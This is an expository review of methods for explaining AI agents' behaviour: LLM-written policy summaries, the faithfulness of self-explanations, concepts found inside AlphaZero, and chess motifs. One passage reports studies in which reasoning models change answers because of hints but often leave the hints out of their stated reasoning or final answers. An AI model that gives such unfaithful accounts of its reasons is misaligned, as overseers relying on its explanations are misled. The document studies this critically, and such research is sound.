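A newer approach tries to obtain names and distinctions together. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures and text, proposes predicates with English names, and a search keeps those that help a robot plan. People might then no longer have to supply the list that Verma and colleagues require or interpret pictures as Konidaris and colleagues had to.

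But successful planning is no evidence that a predicate's name is right if the robot uses a separate classifier to decide when the predicate is true. Suppose a programmer swapped the names "cupboard open" and "cupboard closed" everywhere in Anathema's rules and left the classifiers unchanged. The planning program only matches names with each other, so it would find the same plans and the robot would carry them out equally well, but every explanation that mentioned the cupboard would be false.

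The link between a predicate's name and its use is closer if the vision-language model decides whether the predicate is true by looking at a picture and reading the name. Swapping two names would then change the model's answers, and many plans would fail. The name could still be wrong in a less obvious way. For example, a model that judged "the hand is empty" by whether the arms were in their resting position would make no mistakes in Anathema's recordings, so the search would probably keep the predicate.

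To detect this, someone has to compare the model's answers with people's in situations where the two meanings give different answers. For "the hand is empty", these would include an empty hand held high and a resting hand holding something. Anathema's skills rarely or never produce such situations, so a person would have to think of them and set them up.

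## Language models that put an agent's policy into words

A language model can phrase almost anything without the text templates that Hayes and Shah's system needs for every predicate, but whether its words fit another agent's situation depends on the information someone supplies about that situation. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *From Actions to Words*, called for explanations that do not rely on "human-crafted abstractions", and held that text can summarise raw records of behaviour without predefined rules.

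### From a decision tree to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explain single actions without looking inside the agent. They first *distil* the policy by training a simpler model, here a decision tree, to imitate it. A tree that learns only from the agent's own games soon makes a mistake and ends up in a situation for which it has no example. The training procedure, DAgger, therefore lets the tree act too, records what the agent would have done in the states the tree reaches, and adds these to the examples. This requires running the agent in those states, so a log of its past games is not enough.

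To explain an action, the system follows the tree's questions from the top to the end point for the current state. These questions and their answers are the *decision path*. A template turns each answer into a short sentence. The system puts the list of sentences into a prompt with a description of the task, instructions for reading the list and three sample explanations by a human expert. The language model then writes the explanation.

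In one test game, an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims on a grid of 20 rooms. Agents with a "rescue" strategy deal with rubble and victims as they find them, while agents with a "search" strategy explore every room first. A search agent's paths mostly test which rooms the agents have explored, while a rescue agent's paths mostly test where the rubble is. The path can therefore reveal the strategy even when both strategies lead to the same move.

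The tree chose the same action as the agent 83 to 100 per cent of the time in this game, 78 per cent in Pacman and 75 per cent in the grid game BabyAI. When the two disagree, the system gives no explanation, which avoids some wrong explanations but leaves about a quarter of the BabyAI agent's actions unexplained. As with Hayes and Shah's logs, a match in actions does not establish that the explanation gives the agent's actual reasons. Zhang and colleagues accept this and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

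### Where the words enter

One of the expert's sample explanations for Pacman is that it moved south because there was food and no ghost in that direction, which created a safe path to a higher score. The decision path behind this explanation has eight statements: there is food to the south but not to the north or west, no ghost to the south or west, and a wall to the east but not to the north or west.

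| Words in the explanation | Where they come from |
|---|---|
| "south" | The name of the action |
| "food in that direction" | A feature that the researchers named |
| "no ghost" | A feature that the researchers named, which covers only three squares |
| "safe path", "increase Pacman's score" | The expert's knowledge of the game |

The word "safe" is doubtful. The prompts for two comparison methods contain an example with the same action and explanation, but they list all 13 features of the state. Eight of the values match those in the path, and one of the other five shows that the ghosts are frightened. Pacman can eat frightened ghosts for extra points, so a ghost to the south would have been a reason to go there. "No ghost, so it is safe" therefore does not fit this state, although it would usually make sense in Pacman. The tree did not test whether the ghosts were frightened, so the path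 omits the fact that would have revealed the mistake.

Here, the researchers chose and named the features, and the writer added the purpose. In normal use, the language model adds the purpose, and the system doesn't separately check whether the agent has that purpose.

### Assumptions that fill the gaps

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the path constrains the explanation. They gave GPT-4 either the path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or nothing about the agent's behaviour beyond the current state and action. A human expert then judged whether each explanation identified the agent's strategy. The "ambiguous" states in the table are those where search and rescue agents would make the same move. Each figure for these states comes from 20 explanations. The agent in the last row ignores both rubble and victims and follows a fixed route.

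| Agent | With the path (%) | With sample behaviour (%) | With neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous states | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Search, ambiguous states | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed route | 80 | 5 | 0 |

With neither kind of information, GPT-4 treated every agent in a rescue game as if it were trying to rescue people. This made it seem to do well on rescue agents, but it was right only when the agent was in fact trying to rescue people. A newer model might make better use of the sample behaviour, but no model can tell which of the two strategies an agent is following from a single state and action that fit both.

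People make the same assumption. In *Understanding Your Agent*, the forerunner of this work, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) let ten people ask the language model follow-up questions. The participants found this helpful when the agent was exploring, a behaviour they had not expected, but not when it was clearing rubble and rescuing victims at the same time.

The path also reduced hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In the 2023 paper, the rates were 0 to 15 per cent with the path, depending on the agent and the type of state, and 12 to 60 per cent with neither kind of information. Sample behaviour sometimes raised the rate. For the agent on a fixed route, the rate rose from 30 to 57 per cent, perhaps because a model with little information makes more cautious statements.

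These results are good evidence that a language model needs information about the particular agent, but weaker evidence that the method can handle a learned policy. The agents in these accuracy tests followed hand-written strategies so that the researchers would know the correct explanation. The search and rescue strategies depended on rubble, victims and unexplored rooms, which were all named features in the tree, so the vocabulary was bound to fit.

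### Prediction and preference

In the 2025 study, 29 participants, mostly university students, watched an agent in the rescue game and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with path-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on sample behaviour, or a plain list of the path's statements.

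The comparison with the plain list shows that the language model helps by turning features into an intention, such as reaching the nearest rubble, that people can use to predict a move. The list contains the same features in the same words, but it can be very long. One path in the prompts has 32 statements, most of them about rooms that the engineer is not in or that contain no rubble.

Participants found neither the path-based explanations nor those based on sample behaviour significantly more helpful, although those based on sample behaviour led to worse predictions. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but still liked it because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also preferred a human expert's explanations to the path-based ones, but did not predict significantly better with them. The comparison of predictions rests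 on only 16 cases in which one kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false statements, and concluded that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, but the data are less conclusive. The odds ratio between real and perceived hallucinations was 1.62, where 1 would mean no relation. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10, so participants may have had no ability to spot errors or considerable ability. Preventing hallucinations is still more sensible than relying on readers to catch them.

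Accurate prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is good. Given sample behaviour from an agent on a fixed route, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly 65 per cent of the time, but never identified the reason for it. Its predictions relied on the agent's tendency to go north and south.

### Summaries of a whole policy

Admoni and colleagues' system, SySLLM, describes an agent's general strategy instead of explaining one action. A program called a *captioner* describes each observation and action in text, such as a note that the agent is facing a locked door with a key to its left. A language model reads the captions and rewards from several episodes and a description of the task, then writes several summaries. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SySLLM averages these lists and ranks the summaries by their distance from the average.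 It picks one from the middle of the ranking, because summaries close to the average tend to be too general and those far from it too specific. If the captions are too long for the language model to read at once, it summarises them in parts and then summarises those summaries.

The test agents played small grid puzzles and Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. According to one summary, an agent that sees only nearby squares follows the wall on its right until it meets an obstacle. Each caption describes a single step, so the language model must have drawn this pattern from many captions.

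A language model can supply a short phrase for a pattern in features that already have names. This is an advance on systems that can only join predicates with "and", "or" and "not". For example, given the three-clause formula for the robot with three obstacle sensors, a language model could well summarise it as "the robot stops when its sensors disagree".

In the conference version of *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared SySLLM's summaries with those of six graduate students who train such agents. The students watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into separate points and counted each partial match as half. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84 per cent of the students' points, ranging from 69 to 93 per cent across eight agents. The students accepted 84 per cent of SySLLM's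 points, ranging from 77 to 93 per cent.

The agreement is substantial, but it measures how well a summary fits what a knowledgeable person would infer from watching the agent. The experts also read SySLLM's additional points before judging them, and agreeing with a plausible statement is easier than thinking of it. All the experts rejected the statement that one agent "frequently checks for walls". Whether an agent checks for walls depends on its internal computation, and the captions contain no information about that. Numerical claims are easier to test. According to one summary, an agent usually needs 15 to 25 steps, and its average over 500 episodes was 20.25.

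The user study compared SySLLM's written summaries with videos of moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS, an established method. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192, of whom 145 (75.5 per cent) preferred the text for understanding the agent. Participants also rated the text higher on every measure, including clarity, completeness and accuracy.

A second task tested understanding more directly. Participants saw three summaries, either all text or all video, and matched each to one of three short recordings of agents. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. The text group was significantly more confident in its answers for the short-sighted agent. The preprint describes the text group's performance as equally good or better, but the tests do not support the claim that it was better.

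One participant said the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". The language model had inferred a strategy from captions and had seen no code, but the participant took its description for an account of how the agent works. Well-written text may encourage this mistake more than video does, because people watching a video know they are interpreting it themselves.

### A distinction with no name in the input

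SySLLM depends on human-crafted abstractions, because the researchers wrote its captioners by hand and refined them by trial and error. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the captioners are specific to each environment and suggests using vision-language models instead. Captions from those models would raise the same doubts about grounding as the predicates they propose for robots.

If two states have identical captions, the captions cannot explain why the agent acts differently in them. The same is true of any other vocabulary, but a language model will still produce a fluent sentence. Suppose the captions for the cheese-seeking maze agent gave only the neighbouring walls and the direction of the cheese. The language model would probably write that the agent usually finds the cheese and sometimes gets lost. It might mention a drift up and to the right, but it could only guess that the agent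 was heading for the top-right corner.

The decision-tree method has a partial safeguard, because the system gives no explanation when the tree predicts the wrong move. Its Pacman features give the direction of the nearest food but do not distinguish ordinary pellets from the power pellets that frighten the ghosts. If an agent that sees the whole screen passed up nearby food to reach a power pellet, the tree would often predict the wrong move, and the system would give no explanation. This resembles the empty list in Sreedharan and colleagues' system, but it is a vaguer warning, because the tree may also disagree with the agent when it is too small or has too few training examples. If ordinary food happened to lie in the same direction as the power pellet, the tree would predict the right move and the system would wrongly report that Pacman went for the food.

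A language model trained on text about Pacman might mention the power pellet anyway. It could be right, but it would be guessing from how people usually play, just as GPT-4 guessed that every agent in a rescue game was there to rescue people. Such guesses are least reliable when an agent has learned an unusual strategy, which is when people most need an explanation.

### Reliance on familiar names

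A language model, unlike a conventional planning program, may plan worse when the symbols have unfamiliar names. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, renamed the actions, objects and predicates in planning tasks without changing anything else, and the language models' success rates fell sharply. Recent reasoning models do better on earlier tests of this kind, though deliberately misleading names still cause many failures.

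The study concerns planning, but it suggests that language models rely partly on a symbol's name for its meaning, even when the task defines the symbol. If so, they would have trouble explaining rules about "symbol5", the label that the robot Anathema's program gave to the open cupboard.

A familiar name can also lead a language model to make false assumptions. In the rescue game, language models assumed that rubble blocks agents, although agents can walk through it. They also had the game's north and south reversed. Zhang and colleagues corrected both errors in the prompt, which they could do only because they knew the game and had noticed the errors.

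### Agents that state their own reasons

If the agent is itself a language model, it can state its reasons without a captioner or a tree, but those reasons may not include what influenced the decision. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) test this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* by inserting a word or phrase into a question. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he did it to be helpful. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if adding "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", and should leave it out if the answer stays the same.

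The measure is the correlation between whether an inserted word changes the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions that word. Suppose that 50 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the other 50. The correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6. A model that mentions every inserted word scores zero.

Two models with about eight billion parameters each scored close to zero at first. Training that rewarded them for mentioning a word exactly when it had changed the answer raised the score to up to 0.664. This improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly and inconsistently to other kinds of influence. A different kind of training taught the models to predict which words would change their answers, but they still did not mention those words in their explanations.

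*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, to measure how often that reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer. Young added hints, such as a user's opinion or information about how a grader would mark the answer, to 498 multiple-choice questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An earlier study found 25 and 39 per cent for two models.

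A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress the information, although a short answer may simply leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, since three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

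Answering multiple-choice questions is also different from acting over many steps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that move through grid worlds described in text. Probes often recovered the relevant facts about the state more reliably than the agents' behaviour reflected them. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning with the beginning of its reasoning from another decision and then forced it to act, the action followed the transplanted text. The written reasoning therefore affects what the agent does, but it may not mention everything that matters.

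Reports about a model's own condition, such as "I'm uncertain", raise a similar problem. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes changes in wording that alter such reports but not the model's functional state.

The tests by Cheah and colleagues and by Young both use an influence that the experimenter put into words, such as "secretly" or a user's opinion. The model could always have named the influence, because the question contained its name. If a decision depended on a distinction in the model's activations that nobody had a word for, the experimenters would not have known what to insert or what to look for in the explanation.

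## Chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

An agent's network may contain a distinction that nobody has a word for, and searching the activations directly is one way to find it. Researchers at DeepMind did this with their chess program AlphaZero. It learned entirely by playing against itself and plays far better than any person, so its network may well contain distinctions that people have never drawn.

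AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search program. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the game's result. The search program explores sequences of moves by both sides and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. AlphaZero chooses its move based on this search.

### Concepts that people already had

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network represents concepts familiar to chess players. This matters because, as McGrath and colleagues explained in a 2021 preprint, if a strong network's concepts bear no resemblance to human ones, people will be limited in how well they can understand faithful explanations of its decisions.

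The researchers used linear probes, as Bush and colleagues later did in Sokoban. Each concept was a hand-written function that gives every position a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others, such as king safety and the mobility of the pieces, came from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They trained a separate probe for each concept on every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

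Many of the probes were accurate on the trained network but did poorly on the raw position and on the untrained network, so training must have made the concepts easier to read off. Most of the improvement came after about 32,000 training steps. In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted the network's estimate of the result from the difference in the number of pieces of each type that the two sides had. The weights for the pieces settled close to the values that beginners learn.

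For most concepts, accuracy rose through about the first ten of the network's 20 main layers, then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select moves or compute features not on their list of concepts. They also broke activations down into recurring patterns without using labels, but left most of the patterns in the later layers unexplained.

A different chess network shows a similar decline. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The lower accuracy shows only that the human concepts fade or that the deeper layers store them in a form a simple probe can't read,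 not that unfamiliar concepts replace them.

A probe cannot test directly for a concept that people don't have, because somebody has to write a function that marks where the concept applies. At best, a probe's errors give a hint. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. They took this as a sign that the network looks a little way ahead. The hint was useful because people recognised the pattern in those positions.

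### A vector learned from AlphaZero's choices

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without using human labels. They use two overlapping circles, H for human concepts and knowledge and the abilities these make possible, and M for the machine's. Probing for known concepts can only find what lies in the overlap, M ∩ H. Schut and colleagues wanted examples from M − H, the part of M outside H. They also count new connections between familiar concepts as part of M − H.

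In place of labels, they used AlphaZero's choices. During its search, AlphaZero explores the line it will prefer and others that it will reject. Let z_t⁺ be the activations of one layer at step t of the chosen line, and z_t⁻ the activations at the same step of a rejected line. The method looks for a concept vector v that gives the chosen line the higher score at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for all t ≤ T.

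Here T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Minimising this sum tends to make v *sparse*, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", and they use sparsity to keep the unit small.

Written like this, the problem has a useless solution. If every entry of v is zero, all the scores are equal and the sum is as small as possible. A program therefore needs a further condition, for instance that the scores differ by at least 1. With that condition, a layer with only two activations is enough to show how the method works:

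| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

The vector (v₁, v₂) has to satisfy 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ ≥ 1. The smallest solution is (0.5, 0), which gives the second activation zero weight. The chosen line then scores 1.5 and 2, and the rejected line scores 0.5 and 1.

Suppose AlphaZero also rejected a line that starts with the same move but branches off at step 2, where its activations are (3, 0). The difference from the chosen line is (1, 2), which adds the condition v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 1. The old vector fails this condition because it gives only 0.5. The smallest vector that meets all three conditions is (0.6, 0.2), which gives the second activation a nonzero weight. Schut and colleagues also use rejected lines that branch off at several depths, to reduce the number of vectors that fit by accident.

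A player may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. In these cases, the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero evaluates almost equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

Finding such a vector is not by itself evidence of a concept, because some vector will always satisfy the conditions if there are fewer comparisons than activations and no difference is a combination of the others. One of the layers Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations. They acknowledge that many of their vectors apply to only one position.

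Explanations that use the vector also risk being circular, like those that use "leftish". The vector describes what distinguishes the chosen line from the rejected ones, so "AlphaZero chose this line because it scores higher on v" adds nothing by itself. The vector can explain something only if it is useful in positions that weren't used to find it.

### Can another network learn it?

The first filter tests *teachability*. For each vector, the researchers look for *prototypes*, other positions in which the vector also scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. They randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, the latest one whose preferred move matches the final network's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They train it to copy the final network's move probabilities on the training set,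 then measure how often the two networks prefer the same move on the test set.

This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. With the remaining concepts, after 50 passes through a small training set, a student matched the final network on the test positions as often as a version of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play would have.

Other students learned from positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games, again with the best moves supplied. They improved much less, so extra training alone does not explain the result. But students who learned from prototypes also did better on random positions. The prototypes may have taught chess better in general, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the particular concept. Teaching a student with the prototypes of one concept and testing it on those of another would separate the effect of the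 concept from that of better general teaching.

The student also differs greatly from a human learner, because it has the same design as its teacher and has already had part of the same training. The published learning curves start from a student network with 16,000 training steps. In McGrath and colleagues' training run, a network at that stage lost all 100 games to one with 32,000 steps, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik found that the less-trained network had only a crude understanding of what the pieces are worth. An idea that helps such a player might already be familiar to every grandmaster.

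### Is it new to people?

Schut and colleagues searched positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, so that they would be less likely to find ideas that were already known. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

The second filter tests *novelty* by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and measured the *rank* of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, the last shared layer, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games. The raw positions had ranks of 728 and 730, so the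 higher ranks in the two layers do not come from a higher rank in the input. However, two sets of positions can have similar ranks and still differ greatly in kind.

For each concept vector v, they then asked which games describe it better. They took k main directions u₁ʰ, …, u_kʰ from the human games and k directions u₁ᵃ, …, u_kᵃ from AlphaZero's, and calculated

min_β ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖².

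Each term is the squared length of the part of v that remains after the closest match with the given directions. In the two-activation example, v was (0.6, 0.2). If k is 1 and the main direction of the human games is (1, 0), the closest match is (0.6, 0), which leaves an error of 0.2² = 0.04. If AlphaZero's main direction points along v, its error is 0 and the novelty score is 0.04 − 0 = 0.04.

A concept passes if the score is positive for every value of k tested. This second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that survived the first. Together, the two filters kept about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

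The novelty test has no minimum score, so a concept can pass even if the human games describe it almost as well as AlphaZero's do. The test also compares games played, and people know ideas that they rarely use. A grandmaster may understand a slow regrouping of the pieces but avoid it because time is short. Schut and colleagues chose this measure because they thought judging novelty from a description would be too subjective. Any description in ordinary words will resemble existing ideas, and their method doesn't produce one.

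### Queen to c1

In one prototype of such a concept, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to White's first row (Qc1) and plans to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

Qc1 relieves the immediate pressure on the Black king, and the regrouping gives Black time to organise a defence. Schut and colleagues nevertheless say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any label will probably oversimplify it.

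Suppose an observer asks why AlphaZero did not play Rxh5. The answer "Because only Qc1 keeps the advantage" is true, but the observer could have guessed it from AlphaZero's choice. The answer "To move its pieces across the board" describes the plan but doesn't explain why it works here, when it would be a mistake in most positions with a weakened enemy king. The concept vector is supposed to pick out the positions in which such a plan is right. People can't use the vector's thousands of numbers directly, but they can use other positions in which the same vector favours AlphaZero's choice.

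The vector may also not be the reason for AlphaZero's choice. The two filters test whether the vector is useful and unusual, but neither involves changing the activations along v to see whether AlphaZero then plays Rxh5. Bush and colleagues did intervene on activations in this way when they steered an agent onto a longer route. Without such a test, the prototypes could teach something true about chess that played no part in AlphaZero's decision.

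### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster was given three or four concepts. In phase 1, they looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept, each a prototype of that concept. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They never told the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept.

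| Grandmaster | Before (phase 1) | After (phase 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16, but 7 out of 15 makes it 9.

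A larger inconsistency concerns the standard error. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The eight rises must therefore total at least 13 puzzles. Even if they were spread as evenly as possible, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance would still rarely produce a gain that large, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported figures suggest.

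The study also had no control for practice. No grandmaster studied unrelated puzzles between the tests, or took the second test without studying any. Some of the gain could have come from getting used to the format, or from learning that the answer is often a quiet move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves, but argue that such experienced players already do this routinely and are less likely to be affected. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster missed all 12 puzzles in phase 1, and so had room to learn a general lesson such as "consider the slow plan". The experiment with student networks included a comparison with random positions, and a few more puzzles would have allowed the same comparison here.

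The authors reasonably call the study a proof of concept. It shows that world-class players can agree with AlphaZero more often after studying its lines for just 12 or 16 puzzles. It is weaker evidence that they learned 13 separate concepts, or even the eight on which their scores rose.

### What did they learn?

It is hard to tell whether two people have learned the same concept when it has no name. Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster a different set of concepts to test as many as possible. This was sensible for a first study, but it means nobody can compare two grandmasters' accounts of the same concept.

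The paper allows a comparison between a grandmaster's account and the researchers'. In a puzzle for one concept, the grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 when Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, so White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

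In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. The grandmaster explained that the move keeps a Black knight out of e4, protects f4 and prepares a later pawn advance to b4, and called that advance "not natural". White's king is on b1, so advancing the pawn in front of it breaks a basic rule of king safety.

The researchers describe the shared concept in much more general terms, as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals. The two accounts are compatible, but the grandmaster explains one move, while the researchers' description would fit many strong moves. The researchers admit that exactly what the two puzzles have in common may not be clear. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it, and so may have learned something that neither account expresses.

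Schut and colleagues also tried to describe the new concept through its links with known ones. They fitted a graph whose links show how strongly concepts are related and how often they occur together. The new concept had a positive link to "space", the amount of the board that White controls, and a negative link from it. They read the positive link as a sign that the plan gains space, and the negative link as a sign that gaining space is easier when White has little. Both readings make sense for these puzzles, but if a link of either sign can be explained this way, the links are only a rough guide to what the concept means.

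Ordinary chess words seem to be enough to explain individual moves. "It lures the pawn to h6 so that the queen sacrifice will work" explains the bishop's detour well, and any club player can follow it. Schut and colleagues think the concepts often combine familiar ideas in positions where human principles advise against them. If so, a word for such a combination may be like the eleventh predicate for the controller that counted its ten conditions, a short name for a pattern that otherwise takes many clauses to describe. They note that a truly new concept may need a new term, and other researchers have proposed coining words for machine concepts.

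Teaching a concept by example avoids having to name it, but takes a lot of the learner's time. The grandmasters spent a long time on each puzzle, and the researchers limited the number of puzzles to avoid overburdening them. Grandmasters are also used to learning from themed puzzles. A worker who wants to know why a robot has stopped probably can't study a dozen similar stops first.

People also influenced the search more than the phrase "without human labels" suggests. They chose to look for sparse vectors in two late layers, to compare chosen lines of play with rejected ones, to treat human games as the measure of human knowledge, and to keep only the concepts another network could learn. These choices determine the kind of distinction the method can find, but not the particular ones it finds. The method therefore has much more freedom than Hayes and Shah's system, in which the programmer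 writes every predicate.

Outsiders cannot easily check the results because AlphaZero's code and games are not public. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) instead studies Leela Chess Zero, an open version of the program. Lomasov and colleagues note that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess positions. The network they examined plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but falls to nearly amateur level when the pieces start in shuffled places, so a concept found in standard games may not apply to shuffled positions.

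### Finding words for an engine's ideas

Two later projects start with language. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) combines a chess program with language models to describe the important branches of a strategy, and measures how well a player can follow the description. The paper argues that high-level concepts are easier to interpret than other explanations but don't tell a player which moves to make, now or later. For Qc1, for example, "move the pieces across the board" leaves the player to work out which piece goes where.

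*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses language models to propose new named concepts, called motifs. Each motif is a short program that returns true or false for a position. The paper's system, BinProp, tests each motif on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad. "Ahead in material", for example, is true in 61.5 per cent of the good positions and 5.5 per cent of the bad ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the two percentages differ by more than one point and the motif does not largely duplicate a better one. To explain a move, it selects generally useful motifs that also separate positions reached after that move from positions reached after a weaker one.

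A language model might produce the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" only because this happens to be true of all the good positions it has seen and none of the bad ones. To catch such accidental differences, Press and Golubev add positions that start along the good line but where a later weak move has lost the advantage. The pawn is often still on d6 in these positions, which shows that the motif is irrelevant. They test each motif on eight new positions of each of the three kinds and score it by the lowest of the three accuracies.

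When Press and Golubev asked eight language models for motifs with a simple prompt, the average scores ranged from 3.1 to 17.3 per cent. BinProp clearly improved on this, with averages from 17.4 to 29.6 per cent. However, a program that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35 per cent, because the lowest of three scores out of eight is usually a little under half. A motif can do worse than a coin because it scores zero if it is true of every position in which a later weak move lost the advantage, however well it separates the other two kinds of position. Press and Golubev show three motifs from simple prompting that failed in this way. The comparison with a coin shows how far most of these motifs are from explaining why a particular move is better.

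Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those from simple prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 judgements. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 48.5 to 70.9, includes 50, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. Press and Golubev did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's play.

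A motif is a program, so it specifies exactly what it measures on the board, but its name can still be misleading. A motif called "concrete target", from the language model Fable 5, can be true because of a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king. A player can't tell from the name which of these applies. Another model's motif counts only the material in a central block of squares, and no chess book has a word for that.

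These motifs also have no link to the engine's internals. Press and Golubev explain the preferences of Stockfish 18, and say that their score measures how well motifs distinguish good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine reasons that way. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, took concepts from a network's activations but have no words for them. The two approaches could be combined, because the prototypes that the grandmasters studied are public. Someone could search half of a concept's prototypes for a motif that is true along AlphaZero's chosen lines and false along the rejected ones, then test it on the other half. A motif that passed would be a candidate name for the concept, although it might still not match the concept's vector in positions outside that set.

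## Features extracted from neural networks and named automatically

Schut and colleagues extracted AlphaZero's concept vectors from individual choices between lines of play, but had no names for them. A *sparse autoencoder* extracts thousands of directions from a network's activations at once, and a language model can propose a name for each. Researchers have mostly applied the method to language models, some of which act as agents that edit files or send messages.

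A single activation often responds to unrelated things, so the simpler approach of naming individual activations often doesn't work well. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes this as the problem that sparse autoencoders address.

### A dictionary of directions

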